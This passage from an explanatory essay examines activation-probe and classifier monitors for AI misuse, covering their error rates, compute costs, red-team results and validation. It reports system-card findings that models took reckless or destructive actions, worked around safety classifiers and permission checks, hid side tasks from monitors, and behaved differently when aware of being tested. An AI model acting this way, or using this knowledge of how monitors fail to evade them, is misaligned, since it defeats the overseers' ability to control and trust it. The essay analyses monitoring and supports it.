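The weighted error in the last row is an average of the error rates, weighted by how serious the developer considers each kind of mistake. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. A one-point rise in the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a ten-point rise in the rate of missed attacks. This weighting applies the cost rule for alarms to a setting where attacks are very rare.

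The weights also affect which monitor does better. With these weights, Flash beats the selected probe by 2.0% to 2.6%. With an earlier set that gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the probe beat Flash by 0.9% to 1.3%, although its stricter threshold made it miss 70% of the rewritten attacks.

### Sending uncertain prompts to a language model

The probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that a language model needs to read the same prompt. Kramár and colleagues combined the two using two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the upper one. It sends the prompts in between to Flash for classification.

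Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the total cost depends on the share of prompts sent to Flash, which is 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. If those prompts were of average length, the cost would be about a twelfth or a thirty-third of that of Flash alone. Either would be a large saving, but the one-fiftieth figure holds only if the prompts were shorter than average or the figures describe different settings.

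The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap. They also write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their results the probe's weighted error was 2.5%, higher than Flash's 2.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.2%.

The researchers also note that their probes read only the user's input, so the probes can't detect a response that goes wrong partway through. They didn't test probes that combine all the layers, and they didn't recommend a single design because the error bars were large. They say their methods also do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

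Google has since put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from prepared test sets, some of them built from past user traffic, so they don't measure how many alarms the live monitors raise. At the selected probe's rate of 0.7%, a million short harmless prompts would produce 7,000 false alarms.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used separate language models rather than activations to check users' prompts and Claude's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 5,000 sampled conversations, the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations). It also increased computation by 23.7%. According to Kramár and colleagues, a later 2025 Anthropic report showed that a probe backed by a language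 model could achieve most of the language model's performance with little more computation than the probe alone.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, turned this into a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads activations throughout each exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The final score is

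0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the total is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and a system with a threshold of zero would let the exchange continue.

In development tests on recorded attacks, the best probe used activations from every layer of the model and missed about 1.4% of the attacks, while probes that used fewer layers did worse. On the Rio Grande bridge, by contrast, including more modes of vibration had made small cuts harder to find. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic could generate as many labelled examples as it needed, and training on more than a quarter of them did not improve the results further.

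The tests also give evidence on whether a second check makes mistakes independently of the first. Two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with an external classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the two classifiers cost more to run. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which slightly favours every combination, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

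From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the complete system as a shadow deployment, processing real traffic without its decisions reaching users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It added 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation had. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, puts the added computing at about 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

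### What the refusal rates show

The same summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Since nearly all queries are harmless, 0.05% is effectively a low upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Neither document reports how many of the 500 refusals per million queries were mistakes, so an outsider can't calculate the share of alarms that were real. The figure also doesn't measure how many attempts at misuse went undetected.

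Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but the older figure is a share of conversations, the newer one is a share of queries, and they come from different traffic. Compared with the 0.073% production refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for their last-generation system, the drop is about 32%. Two intermediate designs without probes refused fewer queries than the final system, 0.038% and 0.036%. The better of these used about eight times as much compute as the final system, so the probe's clearest benefit in production was lower compute use.

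Detection rates have to be measured with deliberate attacks. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The last-generation system had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging, but the test was too small to establish that the new system is harder to break.

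Later releases had much higher alarm rates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced safeguards that pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned them conservatively, and they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. This rate is per session rather than per query, but that alone is unlikely to explain the increase, since a refusal rate of 0.05% per query would reach 5% only in sessions of about 100 queries. These safeguards also cover cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests are hard to tell apart. The figure covers all the safeguards, and activation probes may be only one part of them.

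In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The gap directly measures how much false alarms reduce performance, a measurement that managers of monitored machines rarely get.

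### Why a misuse monitor is not an early warning

A misuse monitor checks whether the user in a conversation is asking for, or getting, something dangerous. Forecasting misbehaviour means predicting whether a model will do something harmful that nobody asked for, such as deleting files or deceiving its user. All the production refusal rates above come from misuse monitoring.

The distinction is less sharp for Anthropic's classifiers than for Google's probes. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent has failed, even if a user worked hard to get the explanation. Anthropic's probe can stop such an answer partway through, which De Negri and colleagues would call failure detection.

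The training method also discourages earlier alarms. Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges, but the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 during the shared opening, because half of such openings lead to harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest, so it can score the opening as harmless. De Negri and colleagues did the reverse by labelling the 256 tokens before a loop as positive. Anthropic's choice makes sense for misuse, because a user who has asked only a harmless question should get an answer, but it removes some of the signal that a forecast would need.

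Misuse monitors also use activations mainly to save computation, because a language model could look for the same evidence in the conversation. Forecasts of failure matter most when the text looks harmless, so success at detecting misuse is only weak evidence that activations can reveal a failure in advance.

### Activation readings before release

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's 2026 system cards include "white-box" analyses of the model's own conduct, which examine its activations as well as its behaviour.

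In April, Anthropic reported that it had monitored Claude Mythos Preview's activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the model's card, the monitoring used sparse-autoencoder features for reward hacking, deception, distress and evaluation awareness (internal signs that a model is treating a situation as a test). These readings help researchers decide which training transcripts to examine.

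A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same set of summaries, reports internal signs of this recognition in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. If an assessor discarded that share of 10,000 clean tests, 7,100 would remain, and the 3/n bound would rise from 3 to 4.2 failures per 10,000 tests.

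Researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representations of being tested. Deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, even though fewer than 1% of transcripts in the baseline audit mentioned evaluation. Anthropic wrote that the finding needed more work and released the model before fully resolving it.

In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its activations at the time represented those actions as transgressive. This suggests that the model had not simply misunderstood what was allowed, which helps explain the failures. But the activations come from the moment of the action, so they give no advance warning.

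In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Monitoring of internal use also found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Both the incidents and the workarounds were failures that had already happened. The card lists its white-box analysis under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so its role was to help judge how far to trust the other tests.

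According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. A monitor that reads only text is less informative for such a model, which is a reason to want better readings of its internal state.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 included a measure of evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a particular choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, and objects that the card barely estimates how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour. The assessed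 misalignment risk stayed at "low", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that assessment.

The 43% is also hard to interpret without error rates for the method. If it detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the true share is about 51%. If it instead wrongly flags 40% of the others, the true share is below 8%.

### Validation by probability of detection

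Engineers who inspect aircraft and pipelines obtain such error rates from probability-of-detection studies. They prepare specimens with flaws of known size, mix in sound ones, and have inspectors examine them without knowing which are which. They then fit a curve for the chance of finding a flaw of size a, often of the form

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = α + β ln a

If α = −3 and β = 3 (invented values), with crack size in millimetres, inspectors would find 28% of 2 mm cracks, half of 2.7 mm cracks and 90% of 5.7 mm cracks. Tests on uncracked specimens give the false-alarm rate. Inspection methods are commonly required to show, with 95% confidence, that they find at least 90% of flaws of a certain size. This takes 29 successes in 29 independent trials, by the same calculation that gave 29 healthy cases for a 10% false-alarm limit.

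Permanent sensors are harder to validate in this way because repeated readings of one growing crack only show how the sensor responds to that crack. This is one reason Cawley's method adds simulated damage to recordings from a healthy structure.

Developers could run similar studies on misuse monitors, and have partly done so. For Google's long prompts, the equivalent of crack size could be the share of the prompt that the attack takes up. In the earlier example, the averaging probe's score becomes positive only when the attack fills more than a sixth of the prompt. An operator would learn more from a curve of detection rate against that share than from a single error rate. However, the curve would hold only for attacks like those in the test, because attackers, unlike cracks, can adapt to avoid detection. Rewriting short attacks as stories raised the selected probe's miss rate from 8.6%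 to 42%.

The published results also differ from a good detection study because they come from the companies that built the monitors. Cunningham and colleagues thank outside groups, including the British and American government AI institutes, for attacking versions of their system, but Anthropic chose which figures to publish. Google chose its own test sets and weights. The companies' measurements of computing use and refusals on real traffic are still valuable, because few outsiders could make them.

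There seems to be no public count of misbehaviour that a developer predicted from a model's activations and later observed. Researchers can test monitors on models they have trained to misbehave, much as engineers use metal with machined notches. In both cases, a real fault may respond differently from an artificial one. When a developer retrains a model because of a reading, nobody learns whether the original would have failed. Engineers face the same problem when they scrap a suspect gearbox without opening it.

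A developer can keep a copy of a model that the monitor flags and run it on realistic tasks in a sealed environment to see whether the predicted failure occurs. It would also have to test copies of some models that the monitor did not flag, to find the failures that the monitor missed.
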